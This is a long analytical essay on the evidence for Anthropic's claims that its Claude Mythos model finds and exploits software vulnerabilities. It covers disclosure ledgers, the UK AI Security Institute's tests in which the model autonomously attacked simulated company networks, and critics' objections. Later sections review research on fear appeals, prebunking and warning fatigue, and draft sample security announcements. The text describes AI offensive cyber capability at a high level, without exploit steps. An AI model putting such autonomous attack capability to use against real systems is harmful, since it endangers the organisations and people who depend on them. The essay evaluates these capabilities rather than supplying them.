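She has to make the report hard to guess. If it contained only the words "Model 7, left side", a thief could run every model and side through the formula until one matched. Adding a line of random characters would prevent this. The documents behind Anthropic's fingerprints should also be hard to guess, because each one includes technical details, the steps for reproducing the flaw and a separate fingerprint of the exploit file, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026).

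If a vulnerability report matches a cryptographic fingerprint published earlier, the match proves that the publisher had that exact report by the day the fingerprint appeared. It doesn't prove that the flaw is serious, or even real, or show whether an AI model or a human expert found it. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that the files behind their fingerprints "could be empty".

A few fingerprints also cannot support a claim about a large total. The April post listed 15 fingerprints alongside a claim of thousands of serious vulnerabilities, and some of the 15 were for a report and an exploit of the same flaw.

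A dishonest finder could also reveal only its correct reports. If it published 100 fingerprints and 60 of the reports were wrong, it could reveal the other 40 and appear to have a perfect record. Anthropic guards against this by keeping every fingerprint on its public list, the disclosure ledger, and marking the ones it withdraws. Readers still can't tell what the company left off the list.

According to Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (2026), the ledger's "date committed" comes from the company's own records and can be earlier than the day it computed or first listed the fingerprint. So outsiders can rely only on the day the fingerprint became public. A developer can make that day easy to prove by sending each new list to an independent archive.

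### Anthropic's own evidence

In the Firefox test, Mythos wrote 181 working exploits and gained partial control in 29 further attempts, while Opus 4.6 wrote two working exploits. This is strong evidence because both models attempted the same task. But Opus 4.6 had already found the flaws, so the test measured only how well the models could exploit them, and it ran without the browser's sandbox.

In a broader test, the team ran each model once on roughly 7,000 entry points, the places where a program takes in data, across about a thousand open-source projects. They graded the worst crash on a five-step scale. Opus 4.6 got no higher than the third step, which it reached once. Mythos reached the fifth step, full control of the program, on ten fully patched targets. Both tests compared Mythos only with Anthropic's own models, so they can't show whether a competitor's model was already as capable.

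The estimate of thousands of serious flaws is less well supported. It was projected from 198 reviewed reports, in which reviewers agreed exactly with the severity rating 89 percent of the time and came within one level 98 percent of the time. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* objected that 198 reviews were too few for such a claim, but the number itself is adequate. If Anthropic had picked the reports at random, the true rate of exact agreement would probably lie between 85 and 93 percent.

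Anthropic sent reviewers the most severe findings rather than a random sample. A model may be right about its most obvious discoveries and wrong about many of the rest, and checking only the obvious ones can't reveal that.

Later figures show that agreement depends heavily on which findings are sampled. By November, outside firms had rated the severity of 1,868 findings on the ledger, and their ratings exactly matched the model's on 88 percent of them, almost the same rate as in April. However, the ledger contains only findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report, and serious ones get priority. Agreement was also much lower for the 302 findings that the model rated critical. The firms rated 170 of those (56 percent) critical and 110 one level lower.

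In a progress report published in May, Anthropic said outside firms had checked 1,752 findings that Mythos rated high or critical. The firms confirmed that rating for 1,094 of them (62 percent), judged 493 to be less serious, and rejected 165 as not real. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that, among findings rated by both Mythos and the maintainers, Mythos rated 91.5 percent high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 percent. Anthropic says maintainers often apply project-specific rules that the model can't access.

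The claim of "thousands" is probably still true despite all this. By May, Mythos had rated 6,202 open-source findings high or critical. Even if the unchecked ones were only half as likely as the checked ones to deserve that rating, about 2,500 would be serious. Anthropic could have made the same claim in April with a range and an explanation of how it chose the sample.

### The dispute over hype

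Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who now leads AI science at the AI Now Institute, made the most precise early criticism. In *‘Safety first’ puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin*, the institute's extract from an *Observer* article, she noted that Anthropic had provided no comparison with existing security tools and no false-positive rate (how often the model reports a flaw that isn't there). She also argued that withholding the model, even from independent evaluators, "obscures experts' abilities to independently validate their claims".

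She was right that figures were missing. Carlini and colleagues explained that automatic tools can confirm the kind of flaw they mostly described, in which a program misuses its memory, but they gave no overall rate for Mythos. Anthropic published one in May. Her point about access was too broad, because a British government institute tested the model, though most outside experts could not.

In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, Georgetown computer scientist Cal Newport argued that Claude Mythos's hacking ability was not new. He cited a 2024 study in which GPT-4 exploited 87 percent of the known flaws that researchers gave it, and pointed out that Anthropic had credited Opus 4.6 with finding more than 500 zero-days. He called Mythos's improvement over Opus 4.6 on a well-known cybersecurity test, from 66.6 to 83.1 percent, "solid incremental progress". He recommended almost entirely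 discounting AI companies' claims until someone independent has checked them.

Newport's history usefully corrects reports that Mythos had acquired a wholly new skill, but his reading of the test scores is less convincing. A model that improves from 66.6 to 83.1 percent cuts its failures by about half, and a test on which models already do well can't show a large further gain. The Firefox result did show a large gain, and he dismissed it mainly because of the missing security features, which were also missing for Opus 4.6.

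The critics' most popular evidence came from AISLE, a security startup. It took flaws that Anthropic had showcased, isolated the relevant code and gave it to small, cheap models. All eight models it tested spotted the flaw in FreeBSD, an open-source operating system. A reader commenting on Newport's article quoted AISLE's caveat that the models received the vulnerable code directly, often with hints, so the result was "an upper bound" on what they could do alone. The reader also noticed that Newport had counted this experiment twice, because the head of another AI company had repeated AISLE's result online.

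AISLE responds that cheap models can scan every piece of code, so nobody needs to isolate the right one first. Whether this works depends on how many false alarms the models raise. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, which are small blocks of code, and one contains a serious flaw. A model that always recognises the flaw but also flags 5 percent of the sound functions will raise about 500 false alarms. One that flags only 0.1 percent will raise about ten. AISLE's test shows that small models can recognise a flaw in code that has already been isolated. To show that they can replace Mythos, someone would have to run them on whole programs and count the false alarms.

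The research group Epoch AI settled part of the dispute by treating finding flaws and exploiting them as separate skills. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, 2026) combined about 15 cybersecurity tests, most of which measure exploitation. Mythos was about seven months ahead of where the trend since early 2025 would have put it, with a likely range of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Epoch took some scores from the AI companies themselves, but the tests came from many organisations.

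Epoch could not establish a similar jump in finding flaws. In April, 21 major organisations published 142 percent more serious flaws than the 2025 average, and in May they published 262 percent more. But Anthropic was giving its partners free use of Mythos during those months, and an older model might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already run several AI scanners on their code. Mythos found one minor vulnerability in it, and the lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, saw no evidence that Mythos worked better than the earlier tools. Epoch concluded that Mythos's main advantages in finding flaws were probably fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws matter.

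The critics were largely right that AI could already find flaws, and Anthropic was right that Mythos was much better at exploiting them. Developers would leave much less to argue about if they reported the two skills separately, with a comparison for each.

### The British government's test

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests and published the results soon after the announcement. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73 percent of expert-level challenges, exercises in which it had to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model had completed a challenge at that level before April 2025.

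AISI also built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. AISI tested models from several companies on it, whereas Anthropic's own tests had not compared Mythos with competitors' models. Mythos was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of its ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Opus 4.6, completed 16.

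The network was easier to attack than most real ones because it had no security staff defending it and Mythos faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI had also given Mythos access to the network and told it to attack. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended systems on its own, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. Mythos also failed to complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involved industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office computers, so the failure is little evidence of how well it can attack industrial machines.

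Ten attempts are also too few for a precise success rate, since three successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that in May a newer version of the model solved The Last Ones six times out of ten and Cooling Tower three times out of ten. The rise from three to six on The Last Ones could be luck. The first success at Cooling Tower is more informative, because one success is enough to show that the model can solve it.

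Differences between versions also confused the public debate. According to Epoch, some early comparisons used a weaker version of Mythos than the one Anthropic gave its partners on April 7, which made Mythos look no better than GPT-5.5. Outside testers should therefore name the exact version they tested and state whether customers have the same one.

### What the disclosure ledger shows

A claim to have found thousands of flaws should eventually be followed by thousands of confirmed reports and many patches. On April 16, nine days after the announcement, CSO Online's *Behind the Mythos hype, Glasswing has just one confirmed CVE* (2026) reported that VulnCheck could attribute only one CVE, an entry in the standard public catalogue of software flaws, to the project. By November 9, VulnCheck had counted 442 flaws credited to Anthropic. The later count may use broader criteria, but it still shows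 why nine days was too soon to judge.

Anthropic has published a dashboard and the ledger since May. People have quoted very different totals from them and from related announcements, often without explaining what each total includes.

| Total | Date in 2026 | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 97 | May 22 | Open-source flaws patched, out of 1,596 reported to maintainers |
| At least 129,000 | October | Verified flaws across all of Project Glasswing |
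| 37,966 | November 2 | Possible open-source flaws that Anthropic's models had found, most of them unchecked |
| 7,349 | November 2 | Ledger entries, including duplicates and withdrawn findings |
| 6,009 | November 2 | Flaws that outside firms had confirmed, out of 6,376 they had reviewed |
| 5,087 | November 2 | Flaws reported to maintainers |
| 629 | November 2 | Reported flaws for which maintainers had released a patch |
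| 217 | November 2 | Ledger entries marked "fixed" |
| 442 | November 9 | Catalogued flaws that VulnCheck attributed to Anthropic |

The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) gives the largest total, which covers all of Project Glasswing. The ledger covers only open-source software, so it leaves out flaws that a partner such as Microsoft finds and patches in its own products.

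*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that VulnCheck found only 217 of the November ledger's 7,349 entries marked fixed. Of the rest, Anthropic had reported 4,866 to maintainers, 193 were awaiting a report, 1,654 were duplicates and 419 had been withdrawn. The fixed and reported entries total 5,083, only four fewer than the dashboard's 5,087.

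Published counts of patched flaws differ. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, reports that VulnCheck used the 217 ledger entries marked "fixed", although Anthropic's dashboard listed 629 patched flaws. Anthropic's glossary defines the larger count but not the ledger's "fixed" label, so outsiders can't tell why the other 412 flaws aren't marked that way.

The choice of count also affects whether progress seems to have stopped. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reported only 15 new fixes in the ledger since early September. Over about the same period, the dashboard's count of patched flaws rose by 208, from 421 to 629. Maintainers were still fixing flaws, but Anthropic was finding them far faster, with almost 12,000 new candidates in those two months.

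The percentage fixed depends even more on the starting total. The 217 entries are 0.6 percent of all 37,966 candidates, and the 629 patches are 12 percent of the flaws reported to maintainers. The 12 percent figure is fairer to maintainers, who can't fix flaws nobody has told them about, but the 0.6 percent figure helps keep readers from mistaking every candidate for a proven flaw.

VulnCheck also questioned how Anthropic's rate of valid findings could rise to 94.2 percent while the number of duplicates grew. Both can happen because Anthropic counts a finding as valid if the bug is real, even if someone else had already reported it or the maintainer won't fix it. The rate also covers only the 17 percent of candidates that outside firms had reviewed. If half of the unreviewed candidates were real, there would be about 22,000 real bugs in total, instead of the 36,000 you get by applying the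 94.2 percent rate to every candidate.

The rate doesn't apply to most of the reports maintainers received, either. In April, contractors checked every report before Anthropic sent it. By November, 3,225 of the 5,087 reports, or 63 percent, had gone to maintainers without that check, partly because some maintainers had asked for everything at once. Stenberg received 45 reports about curl, which his volunteers had to check. Of the 34 reviewed by early November, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were minor ones and nine were still undecided. Security experts have examined curl more closely than most software, so a larger share of the reports to other projects may be real vulnerabilities.

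VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of 442 flaws, and took this as evidence against Anthropic's talk of danger. The low number is reassuring about these flaws, but it doesn't show what would have happened without the project, because attackers have less use for a flaw if the maintainer patches it before they hear of it. VulnCheck sells data about vulnerabilities and ended its post with an advertisement, as KIberblick pointed out. KIberblick has an interest too, since it runs a small AI flaw-finding service.

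Anthropic deserves credit for publishing enough for critics to use against it. When three of its totals fell in November, it explained that many reported flaws had turned out to be duplicates of its other findings. But it updates the ledger in occasional large batches, and unclear labels have lost the company some of the trust it could have gained. In June the security expert Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that the company was withholding details and asking people to trust it.

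### A minimum standard of evidence

A developer can meet a reasonable standard without revealing any unpatched flaw. The table compares such a standard with the information available about Mythos in April.

| What to publish | What outsiders can then judge | Available in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Results for older models, competitors' models and ordinary security tools, with the number of attempts and the cost | Whether the ability is new and how large the gain is | Anthropic compared its own models; AISI included competitors |
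| The false-positive rate, and how the developer chose which findings to check | Whether a large total is believable | Severity ratings for 198 reports, but no overall false-positive rate |
| Tests by an outside body, naming the exact version | Whether the results depend on the developer's own methods | AISI's evaluation |
| Who paid the reviewers and who profits from the claim | How much weight to give each statement | Anthropic disclosed that it had hired the reviewers |
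| A date for the next report, with fixed definitions of "found", "reported" and "patched" | Whether the claim came true | A promise to report within 90 days, without fixed definitions |

The comparisons should give all models the same budget, since Epoch could not separate Mythos's skill from the money spent on running it. Cost figures should include failed attempts. Carlini and colleagues did this well for a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD. The run that found the flaw cost under $50, but they explained that nobody could have predicted which run would succeed, and that all thousand runs cost just under $20,000.

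Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortened the usual wait before publishing reports on flaws from 90 days to 30 for the most serious flaws and 45 for the rest. Outsiders can check those reports sooner, but maintainers have less time to prepare patches.

Some people who share Anthropic's concerns about AI think independent evaluators should make such announcements first. The public has good reason to suspect a company that advertises the dangers of its own product, and even sceptics tended to respect AISI's report more than Anthropic's. On this view, Anthropic could have recruited its partners quietly and let AISI publish its results as it does for other models.

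The strongest objection is that people should hear about a safety problem before it is fully proven. A car company that suspects its brakes are faulty shouldn't stay silent until an outside laboratory agrees. An evaluator may also need weeks that defenders don't have, and it usually depends on the developer for access to the model. If evaluators regularly announced bad news, some people would accuse them of working for the companies.

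If the developer and an outside evaluator published on the same day, this would keep most of the benefit of an independent check. The developer could give the evaluator access several weeks ahead, agree in writing that the evaluator may publish whatever it finds except details that would help attackers, and leave the main claim about what the model can do to the evaluator's report. The developer's statement could then focus on who has access and what defenders should do. If the evaluator hasn't finished when defenders need the warning, the developer should publish anyway, label the results as its own, and give the date when the outside results will follow.

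## Wording the announcement

A developer can have good evidence that its model can exploit a software flaw to alter card payments and still describe the danger badly. Writing that no bank is safe warns people about the flaw but doesn't tell a bank's staff what to do. It would be more useful to write that banks need to install version 8.4 of the program by Thursday evening.

Nobody seems to have tested different wordings of an AI capability announcement. The closest evidence comes from health campaigns, online security messages and elections.

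### When a frightening message helps

A "fear appeal" is a message that describes a danger in order to change what people do, such as a graphic warning on a cigarette packet. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined the results of 127 articles on fear appeals, with 27,372 participants. On average, people who saw the more frightening message were 0.29 standard deviations closer to the recommended attitude, intention or behaviour than the comparison group (confidence interval 0.22 to 0.35). A typical person who saw that message scored higher than about 61 percent of the comparison group.

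The effect was about twice as large (0.43 against 0.21) when the message also included an efficacy statement, which assures people that the recommended action works or that they can carry it out. The figures come from different studies on different subjects, so something other than the statement may explain part of the gap.

The type of action made a similar difference. Messages that asked for a one-time action, such as getting vaccinated, had an effect of 0.43, compared with 0.21 for messages that asked for repeated actions, such as exercising. "Install this update" is therefore probably a better request than "remain vigilant".

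Researchers disagree about the effect of frightening messages that have no efficacy statement. Tannenbaum and colleagues found that such messages still helped a little on average, and identified no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired. *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (Witte and Allen, 2000) found that strong fear combined with weak efficacy produced the most defensive responses, such as avoiding the subject. Both findings can be true if some people act on a message while others turn away from it.

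Individual studies also vary widely. In Wong and Cappella's (2009) smoking experiment, the frightening message had no effect when efficacy was low (−0.01) and a large effect when it was high (0.81). In a study of exercise, Wurtele and Maddux (1987) found a very large effect with no efficacy statement (1.42), although that comparison had only 40 people.

It is also unclear whether a message needs both halves of the efficacy statement. Older theories hold that people must believe both that the action works and that they can do it. Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, tested this across 158 comparisons and 19,736 participants, counting only intentions and behaviour. Frightening messages had an effect of 0.35 when they explained that the action works and 0.18 when they didn't. Telling people they could do it made no clear difference (0.29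 with, 0.31 without). But only one of the experiments varied the two halves separately, so the theories may still be right. Until someone runs more such experiments, an announcer with room for one more sentence should explain why the action works.

About 80 percent of those messages concerned health, so an experiment on online security is more relevant here. Van Bavel, Rodríguez-Priego and colleagues (2019), in *Using protection motivation theory in the design of nudges to improve online security behavior*, tested two kinds of message on 2,024 internet users in Germany, Sweden, Poland, Spain and the UK. One described the harm careless behaviour could cause, and the other advised people how to reduce their risk. Both made people behave more securely, but the advice worked significantly better. Combining the two worked no better than the advice alone.

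That result suggests leading with the instruction and keeping the description of the threat short. It isn't conclusive, because security researchers have tried very different designs and got very different results. In *Cyber security fear appeals*, Renaud and Dupuis reviewed the wider research and found disagreement about whether fear appeals are advisable at all.

Much of the research also measures intentions rather than behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found only one that measured behaviour. In that study, adding a fear appeal to a flipchart about tetanus made no difference to how many people got vaccinated. A developer should therefore judge its announcement by how many organisations install the patch, because many more may say they plan to than do.

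Most bank customers can't patch the systems their bank uses, so frightening them serves no useful purpose. Details of the threat belong mainly in the version of the announcement for the staff who run those systems.

### Doomsday language

Sean Lawson, a communication scholar at the University of Utah, argued in a 2011 paper for the Mercatus Center that "cyber-doom" scenarios had distorted US policy. He thought they encouraged centralised, military responses, such as Cyber Command and proposals for an "Internet kill switch", and that repairing and modernising computer systems and letting local organisations respond for themselves would protect people better. If he is right, an announcement that ends with a catastrophe and doesn't mention repairs encourages those centralised responses.

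Lawson and his colleagues later analysed what people wrote on Twitter while watching *American Blackout*, a 2013 National Geographic Channel film about a fictional cyberattack that cuts off electricity across the United States. GrECo's *Does Fear Work?*, a business blog post, reports that some viewers expressed more concern and urgency, but uses the film as an example of how fear can backfire. Tweets are weak evidence either way, because they can't show whether viewers later took precautions such as changing passwords or buying torches.

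The better argument against extreme language is that it may add nothing. Tannenbaum and colleagues found 21 samples in which researchers had tested at least three levels of fear. Highly frightening messages did no better than moderately frightening ones (a difference of −0.05, with a confidence interval from −0.34 to 0.24). The interval is wide, so a modest benefit or a modest harm is possible. Still, there is little reason to expect that adding "catastrophic" to a notice will lead to more patching.

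Dramatic language can also turn out to be false. Ryan Shandler, whose research on trust after cyberattacks appears above, told Georgia Tech that news reports described a major cyberattack at a Florida water plant when the cause was an employee's mistake. A developer can avoid this kind of error by replacing each adjective with the observation behind it, or cutting the adjective if there is none. For example, "with terrifying ease" might become "in 12 of 40 attempts".

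Plain wording can still be alarming. If criminals were emptying accounts, the first sentence should say so.

### Explaining the safeguards

People who read that AI can alter payments may soon hear a rumour that it has done so. Giving them the facts before they hear the rumour, which is called prebunking, might make it less convincing. The best tests of prebunking come from elections.

*Prebunking and credible source corrections increase election credibility* (Carey, Fogarty and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in two countries where a defeated president had claimed fraud. The first had 3,772 American participants shortly before the 2022 midterms, and the second had 2,949 Brazilians in February 2023. One group read short articles on how officials protect elections, for example by testing and certifying voting systems. Another read mainly about allies of the defeated president who had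 accepted the result. A control group read about unrelated subjects.

| Measure | Control group | Read about safeguards | Read about allies who accepted the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans who said Joe Biden was definitely or probably the rightful winner in 2020 | 71.8% | 75.4% | 76.1% |
| Brazilians who were confident in the 2022 election | 56.6% | 63.4% | 64.2% |

The gains of roughly 4 to 8 percentage points are fairly large for a few minutes' reading. They were often larger among people who initially believed there was fraud. In the United States, the articles about safeguards still had some effect on beliefs about fraud when the researchers questioned people again in December.

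In both experiments, the articles about safeguards opened with a warning that "politically-motivated groups are using misleading tactics to confuse voters". A third experiment, with 2,030 Americans in January 2023, tested whether this warning helped. The articles improved five of six measures of trust in elections and belief in fraud without the warning, but none with it.

The evidence is too weak to conclude that the warning stopped the facts from working. When Carey and colleagues compared the two versions, they found a significant difference on only one of six measures. Both versions also corrected false beliefs. In the control group, 19.5 percent believed the false statements about elections, compared with 12.3 percent of people who read the facts with the warning and 10.6 percent of those who read them without it. The articles in the first two experiments had also worked with the warning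 included.

The researchers therefore attribute the improvement to the new facts and found no sign that the warning helped. The warning may have put some people off, since Republicans' beliefs improved less when they saw it. A bank can explain that a second computer system checks every payment, which many customers won't know. It probably gains nothing by adding that irresponsible people are trying to spread panic.

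*Towards Generalizable AI-Assisted Misinformation Inoculation* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2024) tested whether AI could write such messages quickly enough to keep up with rumours. Before the 2024 US election, 4,293 registered voters read an AI-written article that either rebutted one of five election rumours or discussed working from home. Everyone then read an article arguing for the rumour.

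On a scale from 0 to 10, belief in the rumour rose from 4.89 to 5.32 among people who had read about working from home. It barely changed among those who had read the rebuttal, going from 4.85 to 4.78. The prebunking therefore worked mostly by stopping the false article from persuading people. Confidence in the national vote count fell by 0.17 points with the rebuttal and 0.37 without it. A week later, the effect on belief in the rumour was smaller but remained, and the effect on confidence was no longer statistically significant.

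In an experiment on election security, messages that AI wrote alone worked as well as those that people had reviewed. A developer could use AI to prepare answers to ten likely rumours in an afternoon. Someone should still check them, because the AI in the experiment worked from official facts, and perhaps nobody has yet written equivalent facts about a flaw found last week.

Who delivers the message probably matters too. Jennifer Gaudette, Thad Kousser and colleagues have worked with election officials to test the officials' own messages about how they protect the vote, and found that these messages can raise trust. An AI developer doesn't have that kind of standing with a bank's customers, and it has a product to sell. The bank should explain its own safeguards, and the developer should give it the facts in time to do so.

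Outside experts have questioned how well these results apply to real elections. Participants in the work by Carey and colleagues had to stay on an article for at least ten seconds and answer a question about it. Voters at home can scroll past, and they hear the opposite message every day. Nathan Walter of Northwestern University said in Scientific American's *Voting Integrity Messages Fight Misinformation in the Lab* (2025) that "one protein shake doesn't counter all the cheeseburgers you had". The US government has also deleted the web page that supplied the facts for the American experiments.

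The election messages also corrected false claims, whereas a capability announcement contains bad news that is true. Facts about safeguards can stop people from exaggerating that news, but the announcement shouldn't be worded to prevent justified distrust.

### Stating what is uncertain

People fill gaps in a warning with what they already believe. Jardine, Porter and Shandler (2024), in *Cyberattacks and public opinion*, asked 2,025 Americans how their country should respond to imaginary cyberattacks. The scenarios varied which country was suspected and how sure intelligence agencies were, such as 70 percent sure that it was China or 40 percent sure that it was the United Kingdom. Support for retaliation fell as certainty fell, but people gave rivals the benefit of the doubt less often than they did allies.

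Georgia Tech reports that researchers estimated the public wants about 60 percent certainty before supporting retaliation. That threshold doesn't apply to a capability announcement, because there has been no attack to retaliate against. The finding about rivals may well apply, since many readers will think of a particular country if a developer writes that "hostile actors" could soon have the same capability. A developer with no evidence about who is building such a model should write that it doesn't know.

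Stating uncertainty as a numerical range probably won't lose a developer much trust, though writers often fear it will. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Giving a number with a range, such as an unemployment figure and its margin of error, reduced trust only slightly, while vague phrases about uncertainty reduced it more. So readers should trust a developer more if it writes "it succeeded in 12 of 40 attempts, and the true rate is probably between 18 and 45 percent" than if it writes "there is some uncertainty about the success rate".

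### Warning fatigue

If developers announce a dangerous capability every month and nothing visible follows, people may stop listening. There is good evidence that this happens with tornado warnings. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) compared tornadoes across the United States, where about three in four warnings were false alarms, and estimated that a one-standard-deviation increase in the local share of false alarms raised expected deaths by 12 to 29 percent.

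One false alarm seems to do less harm with hurricanes than with tornadoes. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter (1998) surveyed coastal residents of the Carolinas who had faced two hurricanes in the summer of 1996, the first of which largely spared many of them. For most, the earlier false alarm had little influence on whether they left the second time. This may be because residents can watch a hurricane approach for days and judge it for themselves. An AI capability is more like a tornado in this respect, because the public can't see it coming.

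Besides issuing fewer warnings, a developer can say more about the risk in each one. Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn (2015) asked people to decide each night whether to salt a town's roads, using a forecast and advice that was sometimes wrong. Slightly reducing the number of false alarms made no significant difference, but adding the probability of frost made people follow the advice more often and decide better. A developer can rarely give an honest probability of attack, but it can give the facts a defender would use to estimate one, such as whether an attacker needs a password.

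False alarms about AI capabilities are also hard to identify. If little harm follows a warning, as with GPT-2, the warning may have been wrong or it may have worked. A later update should therefore report how many organisations acted on the warning, so that people don't automatically treat a quiet month as a reason to doubt the next warning.

Suppose a software company sends a hospital 50 notices marked "urgent" in a year, and two of them need action the same day. Staff who set aside a day's work for every notice waste 48 days, and those who learn to ignore the notices miss the two that matter. The company could instead label each notice with a deadline, such as "today", "this month" or "no action needed". This would take almost no effort, though nobody seems to have tested it for AI announcements.

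### What to include

Most of the parts of a good announcement follow from this research, but only some of them have direct support.

| Part of the message | What it does for the reader | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| What the test showed, in numbers | Replaces adjectives with something to judge | Inferred from experiments on other news |
| The conditions of the test | Separates a laboratory result from an attack | Untested |
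| What the test did not show | Leaves fewer gaps to fill with guesses | Inferred from the study of blame for cyberattacks |
| Which safeguards still work | Gives a factual reason for confidence | Tested in elections, inferred for banks and power companies |
| Who must act, how, and why it works | Turns concern into a repair | Tested in health and, for practical advice, in online security |
| What the public need not do | Discourages pointless or harmful precautions | Untested |
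| When the next update will come | Gives people a time to check again | Untested |

Reassurance without facts is as much a failure as exaggeration. A careless bank can write "We take security seriously" as easily as a careful one, so the statement tells customers nothing. "We installed the fix on Tuesday" is useful because a bank that hadn't done so would have to lie to say it. "Your money is completely safe" is worse than saying nothing, since no bank can promise that nobody will ever steal from an account. A bank can promise a refund if its rules or the law provide one.

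The same applies to "there is no need to panic", which would not have protected anyone's savings at Northern Rock. A company with no facts to offer yet should say what it is checking and when it will have an answer.

### One notice for three audiences

Suppose an invented AI developer, Larkfield, finds that its model can exploit a flaw in Corvane, an invented program that 200 banks use to process card payments. Corvane's maker releases a fix on Monday, and 140 banks have installed it by Tuesday night. Larkfield plans to go public on Wednesday morning. Its first draft has 80 words:

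> URGENT SECURITY WARNING. Our newest AI model has cracked Corvane, the payment system that millions of people rely on every day. The AI broke in with terrifying ease and could change payments at will. No bank is safe from this unprecedented threat. Criminals may soon have the same power, with potentially catastrophic consequences for the entire economy. We take security extremely seriously and are working around the clock with our partners. There is no need to panic. Please remain vigilant.

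The draft doesn't mention that a fix exists. It tells customers that no bank is safe and, three sentences later, that they don't need to panic. Its only instruction is to remain vigilant, which neither a bank's engineers nor its customers can carry out.

The version for the people who run Corvane should begin with the flaw and the repair:

> Corvane 8.3 and earlier versions have a flaw that lets someone with a login to the Corvane server change payment amounts. We know of no attack. Version 8.4 removes the flaw. Try it on your backup server first, and install it by 6 p.m. on Thursday. If you can't install it in time, turn off remote logins to the server, which blocks the method we used, and compare your payment totals with the card networks' records every hour. Call the Corvane security desk if the totals don't match. We will send the next update at noon on Friday.

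Larkfield has replaced "remain vigilant" with one task and a deadline, because one-off requests did better in the health research. "It removes the flaw" and "which blocks the method we used" explain why each step works. That is the half of the efficacy statement with stronger support. The instruction to try the update on a backup server first comes from ordinary engineering practice, not research on messages. The advice about remote logins gives attackers a small clue, but it helps the 60 banks without the fix more.

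Journalists need the limits of the test in sentences they can quote:

> In a laboratory test, an AI model changed payment amounts in Corvane, a program that 200 banks use to process card payments. It succeeded in 12 of 40 attempts. We had given it a login to the server and switched off the separate fraud checks that banks run. We did not test whether it could break into a bank from outside or get a changed payment past those checks. We know of no attack on a real bank. Corvane's maker released a fix on Monday, and 140 of the 200 banks had installed it by Tuesday night. The other 60 have until Thursday evening to install it. We will publish a new count at noon on Friday.

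This version replaces "cracked" with "changed payment amounts", and "with terrifying ease" with a success rate. The test conditions come straight after the result, so a reporter who copies the opening will probably copy them too. In April 2026 reporters repeated Anthropic's warning but left out its forecast about defence, which is a reason to offer them present facts, such as the 140 banks, instead of predictions. Reporters might still leave these facts out. Larkfield doesn't name the other 60 banks, because their customers could move their money.

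The customers' version should come from the bank:

> You may have read that an AI model found a flaw in Corvane, a program we use for card payments. We installed the fix on Tuesday. A separate system checks payments for fraud. You don't need to replace your card, change your password or move your money. If you see a payment you didn't make, call the number on your card and we will refund it. We will never ask you to move money to a "safe account". We will update this page at noon on Friday.

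This version leaves out the threat to the economy because customers can do nothing about it. The sentence about fraud checks applies the election finding that new facts about safeguards can raise confidence, though nobody has tested that on bank customers. The line about safe accounts is there because criminals often use frightening news to trick people into transferring their savings. The line gives customers a simple way to recognise the trick and, unlike the warning in the election experiments, doesn't accuse anyone of spreading lies.

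A bank that has not yet installed the fix can't use the second sentence. It should write "We will install the fix by Thursday evening, and until then our staff are checking payment totals every hour", provided that staff are doing these checks. Some customers will rightly find this less comforting than the other banks' version.

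## Answering false attack claims and measuring the result

After an announcement that AI can break into banks, people can mistake an ordinary outage or a faked picture of an empty account for proof of an attack.

### How a true warning helps a false claim

Suppose a bank's app stops working and people share a screenshot that seems to show an account emptied by AI. A customer believes such a screenshot is nine times as likely to appear after a real attack as after an ordinary fault. If the customer initially thinks 2 percent of outages are attacks, the screenshot should raise that estimate to about 16 percent. If an AI announcement has raised the initial estimate to 20 percent, the same screenshot should raise it to about 69 percent.

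The customer may be right to think an attack was more likely even before seeing the screenshot, since better hacking tools could well mean more attacks. The mistake is treating the screenshot as strong evidence, because anyone can make one in a few minutes. If a screenshot is equally likely to appear with or without an attack, it shouldn't change the customer's estimate. A bank will therefore do more good by explaining how easy the screenshot is to fake than by arguing about what AI can do. US agencies took this approach when they pointed out that anyone can buy a list of voters.

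### The outages of November 2026

In May 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expressed concern on Fox News about AI-enabled attacks on bank accounts, according to ThreatCluster's *Bessent Warns of AI-Powered Bank Account Hacks* (2026). Six months later, several large American computer systems failed within a few days of one another.

ABC News' *What to know about recent tech outages spurring cyberattack fears* (2026) reports that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded all US flights on Friday, November 13, after cable work at an Arkansas facility overwhelmed an older system. On Monday, what JPMorgan Chase called a "software bug" delayed transactions at several banks. On Tuesday, Apple, the hotel company Marriott and the NSA all had trouble.

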